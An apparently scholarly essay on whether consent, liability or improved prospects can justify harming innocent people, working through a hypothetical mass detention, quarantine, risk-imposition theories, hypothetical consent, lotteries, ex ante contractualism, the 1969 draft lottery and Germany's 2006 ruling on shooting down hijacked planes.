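Thomson herself came to doubt that the bystander may turn the trolley. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008) she imagined that he could also turn it onto himself. She argued that morality does not require him to die for five strangers, but that if he would rather not, he cannot decently make somebody else die for them without asking. Her critics can reply that people may give their own lives extra weight and still recognize that five deaths are worse than one when their own life is not at stake. This reply is fair for a bystander who happens to be near a switch, but less convincing for officials who design a detention scheme that exempts their own neighborhoods.

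### Attackers, suspects and carriers

Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, analyses two justifications for harming someone: that the person is liable, and that the harm is the lesser evil. Police who shoot a man as he reaches for a detonator can appeal to his liability and do not need his consent. But Parry stresses that liability only removes an objection to harming him and does not give a reason to do it. The reason is that shooting him saves his victims. If the police could save them as easily by locking a door, they would have to do so, because the lives of liable people still matter.

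Someone the police wrongly suspect has done nothing to lose any right, however reasonable the suspicion. The officers who killed Jean Charles de Menezes took him for a suicide bomber. Their mistake may affect how much we should blame them, but it could not make him liable to be killed. Most people still accept that the police may hold a suspect for some hours on good evidence, even though some suspects will be innocent. One can defend the arrest of an innocent suspect as a lesser evil, or as part of a system that exposes everyone to the same small risk and protects everyone in return.

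The strength of the evidence also matters. In *Risky Killing* (2017), Lazar argues that the risk of wronging someone counts against an act even when the wrong happens. Killing an innocent person is therefore worse if they were very probably innocent than if the evidence against them was strong. The same reasoning seems to apply to detention. If there is one attacker among the 2,000 residents, each detainee has a 99.95 per cent chance of being innocent, and the police know this when they detain them.

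Quarantine is a harder case for the objection. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without ever feeling ill. In 1907 the city's health officials confined her on an island in the East River, although she had committed no crime and insisted that she was healthy. They released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. In 1915 they found her working under a false name in the kitchen of a maternity hospital, where 25 people had caught typhoid and two had died. They confined her again, until she died in 1938.

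By 1915 Mallon had knowingly put other people in danger, so she may have been liable to some form of confinement. She was hardly liable in 1907, when nobody had yet shown her that healthy people could spread the disease. If the officials were right to confine her then, something other than consent or liability can justify setting aside a right.

Nozick noticed a similar problem with people who threaten others through no fault of their own. He imagined a third party throwing an innocent man down a well onto someone at the bottom, who can survive only by using a ray gun on the falling man. Nozick thought different principles must apply to such threats, but did not work them out. A carrier resembles the falling man because the danger comes from her own body. A defender of consent can therefore allow an exception for people who are themselves dangerous without conceding that the majority may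 lock up anyone whose detention is useful.

This exception does not obviously cover people who have only been near an infected person. If one in 50 of them has the disease, the other 49 are harmless but lose their liberty because nobody can tell who is infected, like the residents of the neighbourhood. But an exposed person does not know whether she is infected, so she has a reason to keep away from others whether or not the state intervenes, whereas an innocent resident knows that she is not a bomber. Quarantines also usually last for days rather than months. European human rights law also requires that confinement be necessary. In *Enhorn v Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for confining a man with HIV in hospital for about a year and a half in total, because the authorities had not tried milder measures first.

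### The paralysis problem

A right against harm seems to imply a right against the risk of harm. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man wrongs him even if the chamber is empty. But nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which might start a fire that kills a neighbour. This leads to what philosophers call the problem of paralysis. If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive a car or open a factory, and governments could not vaccinate anyone or send out ambulances, which sometimes hit pedestrians.

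Nozick (1974) devoted a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to prohibition, compensation and risk. He wanted to show that a minimal state could justifiably forbid people from enforcing justice themselves, because private enforcement risks punishing the innocent. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. If Warren is right, someone who starts from Nozick's account of rights cannot assume that even a police force is justified.

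One answer limits the right to high or unreasonable risks, but Smith shows how hard it is to say which risks those are. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000. A man may then play Russian roulette on a sleeping person if he picks a six-chamber revolver at random from a set of 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it, because the risk is one in 600,000.

A limit would also encourage people to spread risks thinly. In an example by the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump poison in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. If the limit lies between these figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes anybody's right. Yet dumping it in the river is far more dangerous, because it has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody.

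McCarthy prefers to say that every risk infringes a right but good enough reasons can justify the infringement. He thinks the roulette is wrong because the player intends to impose a risk. Smith objects that a wish for toast is a very poor reason for infringing a right, and that if it is good enough, rights must carry little weight. He also does not think the player's intention is what makes the roulette wrong. If the man's toaster breaks and somebody offers him toast in return for playing roulette on his neighbour, he may have no wish to endanger anyone, but accepting would be almost as bad as playing for fun.

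Smith's own answer is that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of what someone does, meaning harms that would need no special explanation. A revolver's bullet has to be in some chamber, so no special explanation is needed if it is in the one that fires. A fatal fire from making toast would need one, such as a faulty wire. On this account, choosing detainees by lottery puts every resident at high risk, because somebody's name has to come up. An ordinary car journey does not put people at high risk, and apparently neither does a whole nation's traffic, since each crash has its own explanation, even though a transport minister knows that people will die every year. Smith suggests that one could also recognise a right against highly probable harms. That would protect people from some of the risks that his account leaves out, but it would again raise the question of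 how probable a harm has to be.

A detention lottery also differs from traffic in that, after the draw, the police have to take particular people from their homes. Even if a one-in-500 chance of selection infringes nobody's rights, locking up the people selected infringes theirs.

Another answer treats acceptable risk as a fair exchange. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly fits this description. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) similarly tries to take account of the rights of both those who impose risks and those who face them. Requiring a fair exchange may rule out detention by neighbourhood, as well as a factory whose owners live upwind of its smoke. Detention by lottery comes closer to meeting the requirement, but the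 police would still imprison people who refuse to take part.

Some philosophers add a requirement of compensation. Nozick thought that a state could stop an epileptic from driving but had to compensate him for the disadvantage. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sees compensation as a compromise when banning a useful activity would be too great a loss. But payment cannot help someone who has died. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm therefore proposes a limit on imposing risks of harm that nobody could realistically repair. Applied strictly, this limit would bring back the paralysis, because it would forbid driving, which sometimes kills people.

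*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm 2016) concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold. That may be true of a general right against risk, but the city's detainees do not need one. They can claim a right against severe harm that officials deliberately impose on people they have picked out, and that right is compatible with almost everything that makes modern life possible.

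### When the people protected refuse protection

Discussions of consent in this dispute usually concern the people who would bear the burden. Parry considers cases where the people a measure would protect do not want it. He imagines a man in a lift whose enemy is sawing through the cable. A rescuer could shoot the attacker, but the man is a committed pacifist and tells her not to. Many philosophers think she must then not shoot, just as a doctor must not give blood to a competent patient who refuses it on religious grounds.

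In a variant of the case, five people are in the lift and four of them refuse help. Parry thinks the rescuer may shoot the attacker, because he is liable and the life of the one person who wants help is enough to justify killing him. In another variant, she has only a grenade, which would also kill an innocent bystander. If all five wanted help, she might be justified in killing the bystander to save them. But because four refuse, Parry argues, she can count only one life against the bystander's and may not throw the grenade.

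He explains this by arguing that people control how others may use their welfare as a justification, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. In his example, a patient called Bob refuses a life-saving drug that comes as a gas. A doctor may not pump it into Bob's room to save him. But the doctor may be permitted to pump it into a shared ward to spare the patient in the next bed a lifelong illness, even though Bob will breathe it too. The other patient benefits less than Bob does, but has agreed to the benefit.

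Seth Lazar objects that a life remains valuable to everyone, whatever its owner says. Parry answers that a refusal can defeat a reason without destroying the value behind it, as the blood transfusion shows. A rescuer might also say that she is preventing an injustice rather than benefiting the man in the lift, but Parry doubts that preventing an injustice could alone justify a killing. He thinks that if we could stop only one of two falling rocks, we should stop the one that would kill one person and break another's leg rather than the one that a murderer has pushed at a single victim.

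In the city example, this argument reduces the benefit the council may count. The council counts 1,200 life-years for a million residents. If one resident in six validly refuses the protection, and those who refuse are as likely as anyone else to be among the 30, the council may count only 1,000, which leaves no surplus. If one in five refuses, the measure falls 40 life-years short of breaking even. If harming innocent people requires a benefit five times as large as the harm, the council would have to prevent 125 deaths if nobody refused, and 250 if half the residents did.

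This differs from majority rule because a measure that saved enough willing people could go ahead even if most of the city refused, and one that would otherwise only just pass could fail because a single person refused. The detainees gain very little by refusing, since their share of the protection is only about 2.4 of the 1,200 years. They therefore depend on other people to reject a benefit for which those people give up nothing.

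Those who refuse protection may also deprive neighbours who want it. Parry considers a lift in which four people ask for help and a fifth, Rafi, refuses. If killing a bystander is justified only when it saves five lives, Rafi's refusal leaves the other four to die, and he would seem to have a duty to consent. Parry denies that he has this duty, and compares him with a man crossing a tramline while a trolley is heading for four people further up. If the man stayed where he was, five people would be in danger, and a rescuer could justify turning the trolley onto a bystander. But it would be absurd for him to stay for that purpose. The claims of the four have already been given full weight and were not enough to justify killing the bystander, so Parry thinks that using them again to require a fifth person's help would count them twice.

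The comparison is imperfect because the man on the tramline would have to create a danger, whereas Rafi is already in one. It is less strange to ask Rafi not to withdraw a reason that already exists. Even so, if he sincerely does not want anyone to kill for him, it seems wrong for the rescuer to cite his life as her excuse.

Parry applies the idea to the British protests against the invasion of Iraq in 2003, whose slogan was "Not in My Name". The government had argued partly that the war would protect people in Britain. Parry suggests that the protesters made the war harder to justify by refusing that protection, and so did more than express an opinion.

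Opposing a policy is not always the same as refusing its benefits. A resident who votes against the detention may doubt the forecast, or may want the police to protect her in some other way, and would still be glad to survive. Before reducing its total, the council would have to find out whether she was refusing the protection or only opposing the policy. It would also have to tell people about the measure. Parry's rule excludes only the welfare of those who validly refuse, so young children and people who have never heard of the plan still count. Unless the rule also requires officials to ask people who are able to answer, a council could keep its total high by not telling residents about the plan.

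## Consent that people would give but have not given

The council is unlikely to persuade 2,000 people to go to jail, so its supporters may argue that something else can replace the detainees' explicit agreement. They might say that the detainees have agreed without saying so, that they would have agreed if asked at the right time, that they could rationally have agreed, or that they ought to have agreed. Unspoken agreement is actual consent if it is genuine. In the other three cases the detainees have not agreed, and the council has to explain why that does not matter.

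### Silence and residence

When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the proposal. Philosophers call this *tacit consent*. Silence counts as consent only if the members know that the chair will take it as agreement and can object without losing much by it. John Locke argued in 1689 that even someone travelling freely on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume answered in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying there, although he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

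Living in the city is also a poor sign of consent to the detention. Most residents settled there before anyone proposed it, and many would have to leave their jobs and friends to move. A resident who stayed after the council announced the measure would be closer to consenting, but only if moving was easy and everyone understood that staying counted as consent.

### A contract that nobody made

Dworkin made the best-known objection to hypothetical consent in *The Original Position* (1973), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all." He granted for the sake of argument that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose Rawls's principles of justice, and asked why this should matter to people who had never made the choice.

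Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would probably have agreed before the game to throw in any hand dealt from a short deck. Dworkin thinks this hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the argument that throwing in the hand is fair and sensible. In another example, a man who does not know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

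Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, his likely agreement helps to justify giving him one. The doctor is relying on what this particular man wanted at the time and cannot ask him, whereas the police can ask the city's detainees, who are awake.

Rawls's defenders reply that he never claimed anyone had made a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his imaginary choice as a perspective that people can adopt when they reason about justice. On this reading, if people would agree to a policy under fair conditions, that is evidence that the policy is fair, whether or not they have agreed to it. Dworkin says much the same about the poker game.

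Governments enforce some fair rules, such as those on jury service, against people who never accepted them. Under this reply, the council can still try to show that the detention is fair in the same way. But it cannot claim, as it wanted to, that the detainees have waived their right, and they are free to dispute its reasons.

### What people could accept, and what they should

Parfit (2004), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, discusses a claim he attributes to Kant that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they cannot possibly consent. Some of Kant's interpreters take this to mean that we must give people a chance to say yes or no. This reading implies that a surgeon acts wrongly by saving an unconscious patient. Parfit proposes instead that an act is permissible only if the people it affects could *rationally* consent to it.

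How much this principle forbids depends on what people have reason to want. If they had reason to care only about themselves, hardly anyone could rationally accept a loss for the benefit of strangers, and the principle would rule out almost every policy that makes someone worse off. Parfit relies on the view that other people's good also gives us reasons. On this view, a detainee could rationally accept six months in a cell as part of a plan that saves 30 lives.

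But the detainee could also rationally refuse. A soldier who volunteers to draw the enemy's fire and a soldier whose commander forces him to do it could both rationally consent, but only the volunteer has consented. Parfit's principle states only a necessary condition for permissibility, so an act can meet it and still be wrong. People can rationally consent to almost any generous sacrifice, so it would be odd if the possibility of such consent were enough to make an act permissible.

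The American philosopher David Estlund offers a more ambitious substitute, which he calls *normative consent*. Most people accept that consent given at gunpoint is void, and Estlund asks why a refusal should never be void. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger replies that he does not accept her authority. Estlund thinks that if it was wrong of him not to accept it, his refusal has no effect, and he must obey her as if he had agreed.

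Critics say that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing, because whatever makes it wrong to refuse consent would be enough to explain why the passenger must help. Estlund answers that something can be a reason even if it rests on deeper reasons.

To use Estlund's idea, the council would have to show that each detainee has a duty to agree. It takes about 67 detentions to save one life, and it is hard to believe that someone does wrong by refusing to spend half a year in a cell for a 1/67 share in saving a life. Even if refusing were wrong, the police might still have no right to detain them. The judge who called David Shimp's refusal to donate bone marrow indefensible still would not order him to donate. Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories, including Estlund's, have too few of the virtues of willing consent to establish even a duty to obey the state.

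### A draw among everyone, or among 10,000

A more promising argument starts from interests that people actually have. In a draw among all of the city's million residents, each can expect to gain slightly more than they lose. They therefore all have a reason to agree before the draw, as long as a year in detention is no worse for them than a year of life lost.

Now suppose the police draw the same number from a known minority of 10,000, such as the members of one small religion. Each member has a one in five chance of detention. The expected loss is 36.5 days, more than 80 times the gain, which is still 10.5 hours.

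| The police draw 2,000 people from | Chance of detention | Expected loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 residents | 1 in 500 | 8.8 hours | 10.5 hours |
| About 833,000 residents | 1 in 417 | 10.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| A known minority of 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 36.5 days | 10.5 hours |
| One neighbourhood of 2,000 | Certain | 182.5 days | 10.5 hours |

The argument therefore allows the council few exceptions. If the council exempts more than a sixth of the city, the people left in the draw expect to lose more than they gain. Exempting children and people over 65 would exceed that limit in most cities.

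Even a draw that includes every resident will not suit all of them. A woman who looks after a young child alone may find six months in a cell far worse than other people would. If a year in detention is more than 1.2 times as bad for her as a year of life lost, she has reason to refuse. A city of a million people will contain many residents like her, so the council can claim only that the average resident has reason to agree.

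Universal support would not settle the matter either. Mongin (2016) argues that unanimity has no normative standing if people do not share the reasons for it, and calls such unanimity "spurious". Suppose half the residents expect the measure to prevent 30 deaths and think detainees will soon recover, so that a year in detention is half as bad as a year lost. They count a gain of 1,200 years against a loss of 500. The other half expect it to prevent 100 deaths but ruin the detainees' lives, so that a year in detention is twice as bad as a year lost. They count a gain of 4,000 years against a loss of 2,000, so everyone approves. But if the measure would in fact prevent 30 deaths and ruin the detainees' lives, it would save 1,200 years and lose 2,000. Each half approved only because it was wrong, the first about the harm to detainees and the second about the number of deaths prevented.

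### Harsanyi's equal-chance observer

The economist John Harsanyi tried to extend this kind of agreement to policies whose burdens fall on a known group. In 1953 he imagined someone choosing between policies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. For *n* people with levels of welfare u₁ to uₙ, her expected welfare is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

which is the average for the whole society. In the city, she has 30 chances in a million of gaining 40 years and 2,000 in a million of losing half a year, so she approves of the measure. She approves just as much if the police draw only from the known 10,000, since she imagines that she might turn out to be outside that group. Its actual members have no such chance. Her choice gives them no reason of their own to accept the measure, unless they already believe that gains and losses to different people can be summed.

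Harsanyi published a second argument in 1955 that does not rely on the observer. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) summarise it in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*. If society evaluates risks by expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) and prefers whatever improves everybody's prospects, it must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities.

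The preference for improving everybody's prospects applies only when nobody stands to lose, but the theorem turns it into a rule for cases where some people do. If each person has the same weight in the sum, a loss of 36.5 days to each of 10,000 people counts for no more than the same total loss spread across the city.

The American economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum leaves out how fairly chances are distributed. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, the sum is the same whether the doctors toss a coin or choose a patient themselves. Many people think tossing the coin is fairer.

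### Workmen who draw lots

Thomson's version of the argument uses real chances instead of imaginary ones. She supposes that six railway workmen draw lots each morning for their places, five on one track and one on another. If a trolley runs away towards the five, a bystander can turn it towards the one. Before the draw, a policy of turning the trolley reduces each man's risk of dying in such an accident from five in six to one in six. All six have reason to want the policy, so the man who draws the place on the other track cannot complain that the others designed it to favour themselves over him.

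The lone workman can still say that he never gave his consent, and that his interests have changed. Dworkin distinguishes a person's *antecedent* interest, which is what is in their interest given what they know at the time, from their *actual* interest, which is what turns out best for them. Before a race, someone with a ticket on an outsider might gladly sell it for twice what he paid, but it would be unfair to take it from him at that price when the horse was about to win. The workman is in a similar position when the trolley comes, except that he stands to lose his life.

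If improving everyone's prospects were enough to justify a policy, it would also justify much more disturbing ones. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery" in which the state would kill a healthy person, chosen at random, whenever that person's organs could save at least two others. If it worked as described, it would give everyone a better chance of a long life. Some people object that it would punish those who look after their health. But many would reject it even if everyone were equally likely to need an organ, because they do not think the state has the right to kill someone who refuses.

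### Ex ante contractualism

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out and criticises a theory by the philosopher Johann Frick. Like Scanlon, Frick compares one person's complaint with another's, without adding complaints together. But he measures each complaint by the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a one in a thousand risk of death gives someone a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Scanlon originally judged complaints by outcomes, but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

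Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Suppose a full life scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg scores 8 and death scores 0. The risky vaccine then gives each child an expected score of 9.99, so anyone choosing for one child would prefer it to the first vaccine's 8. Frick argues that the same reasoning applies to every child. About 1,000 of them will die, but the doctors can truthfully say that, at the time they had to choose, the risky vaccine was in each child's interest.

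He would forbid a third vaccine that fully protected 999,000 children but was certain not to protect 1,000 others, whom doctors could identify in advance by their genes. The expected number of deaths is the same, but those 1,000 would never have had a chance of surviving, and nobody could tell them the vaccine had been chosen for their sake.

On this theory the council may hold a lottery among all its residents, if their circumstances are alike, but may not draw only from the 10,000. The theory protects the minority very strongly. The measure would have to prevent 1,250 deaths, instead of 30, before a minority member's net loss fell to what any other resident would lose if the council did nothing. At that point the measure would give each resident about 18 extra days of expected life, so members of the minority, who lose 36.5 days, would have a net loss of about 18. For a neighbourhood of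 2,000, the measure would have to prevent 6,250 deaths. If complaints depend on outcomes instead, pairwise comparison lets the council detain everyone in the neighbourhood to save one life.

Frick accepts that a limit this strict is hard to defend. He considers a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use up money that could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Under contractualism, the rescuers should save Jones, although leaving him would save two lives on average, because he faces certain death and nobody else's risk would change by more than two percentage points. The same holds if there are 1,000 other miners and leaving him would save 20 lives on average. Frick thinks that the rescuers should leave Jones once enough other miners are at risk, and that other moral principles then have to override contractualism. Rüger replies that supporters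 of rival theories could avoid bad results in the same way.

The theory also gives an unlucky person little basis for complaint afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. A man who lost his job while in detention would be told that accepting the risk of detention had been in his interest, and that he was owed nothing more.

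### Deciding with full information

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) deny that better prospects for everyone are a sufficient reason to choose a policy. They imagine that Teresa, a stranger, can give one of two medicines to Adam and Bill, two children who are about to go blind. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, scored at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second would leave one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, scored at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get full sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected score of 0.825, so a guardian choosing for either child would prefer it.

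But Teresa can work out more than the guardians can. She knows that the unequal medicine will leave one child much worse off than the other. If she knew which child, whether Adam or Bill, she would choose the equal medicine for his sake, even though it has a slightly lower total. Since no further information could change her mind, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now. They add that the guardians prefer the unequal medicine only because they do not know what will happen, and Teresa would not accept that as a justification if she could easily find out.

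The argument works only if Teresa is right to give extra weight to the worse-off child, which a utilitarian would deny. It also does not apply to choices that affect only one person. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa could not tell in advance which medicine she would choose with full information.

By the same reasoning, the council should decide whether to hold the city's lottery as if it already had the names, whichever they turn out to be. It may hold the lottery if it would lock up 2,000 named people to save 30 lives, but not if it thinks this would be wrong. The residents' prospects no longer affect the decision. This does not automatically help the detainees, since extra weight for the worst off favours the 30, who would otherwise die.

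Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether an equal chance is valuable in itself. On one view, drawing lots is fair only because it prevents favouritism. On another, a chance is itself something to share out, and someone who had a fair chance and lost has less to complain about than someone who never had one. If the second view is right, the council has a further reason to favour the lottery, because every detainee had the same chance as everyone else.

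They also argue that Teresa need not follow the children's preferences even if Adam and Bill were adults, because the medicine is hers and she is not interfering with any choice that is theirs to make. The city does not own its residents' freedom as Teresa owns her medicine. If adults who understood the odds actually agreed to a detention lottery, their agreement would help justify it, even though none of them knew who would lose.

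### Whether ignorance can be assumed

Rüger tests ex ante contractualism with a case in which the ignorance is real but does not seem to matter. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent scars. Someone else has to choose which. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will spare her, because her life outweighs any one person's scars, which lower a score of 10 only to 9.5.

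Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which. Shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected score of about 9.62, and shooting at the rest gives about 9.52. Under ex ante contractualism, the chooser should now let the villain kill someone so that 25 others can avoid scars. Rüger cannot see why the opaque boxes should matter. He thinks the theory brings back the adding of small harms that contractualists set out to avoid. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, similarly concludes that many contractualist principles seem to be aggregation under a different name.

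The city's council could exploit this. Suppose it has chosen a neighbourhood at random but keeps the name in a sealed envelope. As far as the residents know, each faces the same 1 in 500 chance as in a lottery, and the detention is in everyone's interest until somebody opens the envelope. Frick can answer that officials may rely on ignorance only when removing it would be too burdensome, and opening an envelope is easy. That would stop the council from withholding the name, but it does not help with Rüger's hostages, whom nobody can identify.

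*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints only by objective risk, meaning how likely the harm really is, regardless of what people know. On that view, the residents of the neighbourhood named in the envelope already have a full complaint. But if the world is deterministic, the result of tomorrow's draw is as settled as the name in the envelope, and Rüger doubts that objective chances exist.

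A person's prospects also depend on how they are described. The same woman may have a 1 in 500 chance of detention when described as "Maya Cole" and be certain to lose half a year when described as "the first person the police will detain". *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of choosing what improves everyone's prospects is incomplete unless it specifies which descriptions count. If everyone only has to do better under some way of describing people, the principle amounts to a version of utilitarianism. The paper favors a reading on which people must do better under every description. Read strictly, that requirement would not support even the city's lottery.

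In the case of the known 10,000, everyone knows the relevant facts, so the council would have to ask people to pretend they did not. Pretending is a good way to expose bias, since someone who supports a harsh rule can ask whether they would still support it if they did not know which side of it they would be on. But Dworkin pointed out a difficulty with using it for more than that. If a policy is obviously unfair to some people, we can reject it for that reason without imagining any ignorance. If it is not obviously unfair, making people ignorant changes what is in their interest, and we no longer learn what is in the interest of people who know who they are.

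The 10,000 object that the other 990,000 people are exempt from the draw. They are not asking for special treatment themselves. A thought experiment in which nobody knows their own group leaves out the fact that the 10,000 are complaining about, so their answer behind this veil of ignorance cannot show that the complaint is mistaken.

### The draft lottery of 1969

Governments have used lotteries to impose larger sacrifices than six months in a cell. On 1 December 1969, during the Vietnam War, American officials drew 366 capsules from a glass jar, each containing a date. The order of the draw decided when the army would call up men born between 1944 and 1950. The first date drawn was 14 September. Men whose birthdays were among the first 195 could expect to be called up in 1970, unless they had an exemption.

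The lottery was meant to be fairer than the old system, which gave local draft boards wide discretion. But the officials had put the capsules in month by month and mixed them badly. The average position of the December dates was about 122, compared with about 201 for the January dates. Little had gone wrong if lots are fair only because they prevent favouritism, since nobody had meant to send men born in December to war, but if each man was entitled to an equal chance of avoiding the draft, those men had received less than their share.

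A larger inequality was in who had to enter the draft lottery. Women and older men were exempt, and students could still postpone their service. Most states did not let people under 21 vote until 1971. Apart from the problem with the mixing, the draw treated the men in it equally, but other people had chosen that minority. One can defend an age limit because nearly every man is young at some time, though some generations are young when there is no war to fight.

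The men entered in the 1969 draft lottery also did not obviously gain from it. In a war against an invader, a young man might accept the risk of conscription in return for protection, as the city's residents might accept their lottery. That case was much harder to make to an American in 1969. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker later found that men whose numbers put them at risk turned more strongly against the war than men with safe numbers. The lottery was a fairer way to share the burden among those who faced it, but whether the government should have imposed that burden at all is a separate question.

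### Shooting down a hijacked airliner

On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. Police evacuated the city centre, and two fighter jets followed him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He got his call and landed without a struggle.

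This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass an Aviation Security Act in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if it had to be assumed that someone would use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. Air force pilots first had to try to warn the plane and turn it back. Six frequent flyers complained that the law would let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime.

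The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down the provision on two grounds. It held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to deal with disasters of this kind, and that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their human dignity. In a commentary on the ruling, Lepsius sees it as raising the ultimate question about balancing security and freedom, which is whether security can override the life of an individual.

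The court's reasoning about dignity begins from the principle that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane are defenceless and cannot escape the hijackers or the air force. According to the court, a state that shoots them down uses their deaths to save others and decides by itself whether they will live. Yet they too are victims who deserve its protection. The state also has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

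Some lawyers had suggested that, by boarding, passengers and crew consent to the risk of being shot down, but the court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". The suggestion fails every test of tacit consent, since travellers do not regard boarding as consent to that risk, and many have no practical alternative to flying.

Others had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway and would lose only minutes. The judges answered that the constitution protects life and dignity equally, however long a person has left. They also doubted that anyone on the ground could know that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association told them that fighter crews can see little of what happens inside another plane, and that people could usually only guess at the hijackers' aims. Cabin crew added that the situation on board could change within seconds, while messages had to pass from the cabin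 to the cockpit and then to the ground.

The court also rejected the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon. It did not decide whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives to save the state from destruction, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents on a smaller scale. It held that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would respect their dignity, because they had chosen their course and could turn back at any time. But the court found even that part of the provision void, because the federal government had no power to enact it.

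The ruling is a hard test for arguments from people's prospects. Suppose a plane carrying 150 people is heading for a stadium, where 1,000 will die if it hits. If the passengers will die either way, a policy of shooting down such planes improves nearly everyone's prospects before anyone boards, even those of people who fly every week. People are less likely to agree to the policy if mistakes are possible. If one suspected plane in ten would have landed safely, a frequent flyer who lives far from any likely target has good reason to oppose it. The judges did not need to consider this, because in their view dignity does not depend on what a person could expect to gain.

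The claim that the state would be using the passengers is the most doubtful part of the reasoning. Their deaths do nothing to save the people in the stadium, who would be saved just as well if the plane were empty. The passengers resemble the person on the trolley's side track more than the man on the footbridge. The wrong might be better described as the state killing innocent people without their consent, but then the court has to explain why no number of lives on the ground could justify that. Uncertainty about the facts does not explain it, since the ruling also applies when the facts are clear.

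Another criticism is that the ruling left officials without lawful guidance in the worst cases. The judges expressly declined to say whether someone who shot down a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would order a plane shot down in an emergency despite the ruling, and some air force pilots replied that they should not obey such an order. In 2012 the court relaxed its limits on using military weapons in catastrophes but kept its conclusion about innocent passengers.

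Many people disagree with that conclusion. In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015), a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a football stadium, and the audience decides whether he is guilty of murder. When German television showed a film of the play in 2016, about 87 per cent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. The passengers were fictional, though, and few of the voters were about to fly.

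## Consent by a group: votes, vetoes and compensation

Television viewers cannot consent to a passenger's death, but perhaps the passengers can decide together. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone that hijackers had flown other planes into the World Trade Center. One passenger told his wife that they were voting on whether to rush the hijackers. They attacked, and the plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field, killing everyone on board. A passenger who had voted against the attack would still have shared its risks. The council would like to say that the city can decide the same way, with 998,000 residents voting for the detention and 2,000 against.

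### Who agrees, and why

Public health officials face a similar problem when a policy must cover everyone or nobody. A town cannot fluoridate the water of only those residents who want it. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when officials may treat a divided group as if all its members had agreed. He does not think groups literally consent, and he treats this question as separate from whether a majority has the authority to pass laws. Patients, for instance, cannot decide by vote whether a doctor may treat one of them.

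He takes group consent seriously because people often want to limit their own choices. Someone may put an alarm clock out of reach of the bed, and a gambling addict may want the town to ban gambling. If officials needed everyone's agreement, a single objector could stop everyone else from limiting their own choices in this way. The simplest rule would therefore be that a group consents when a large enough share of its members do.

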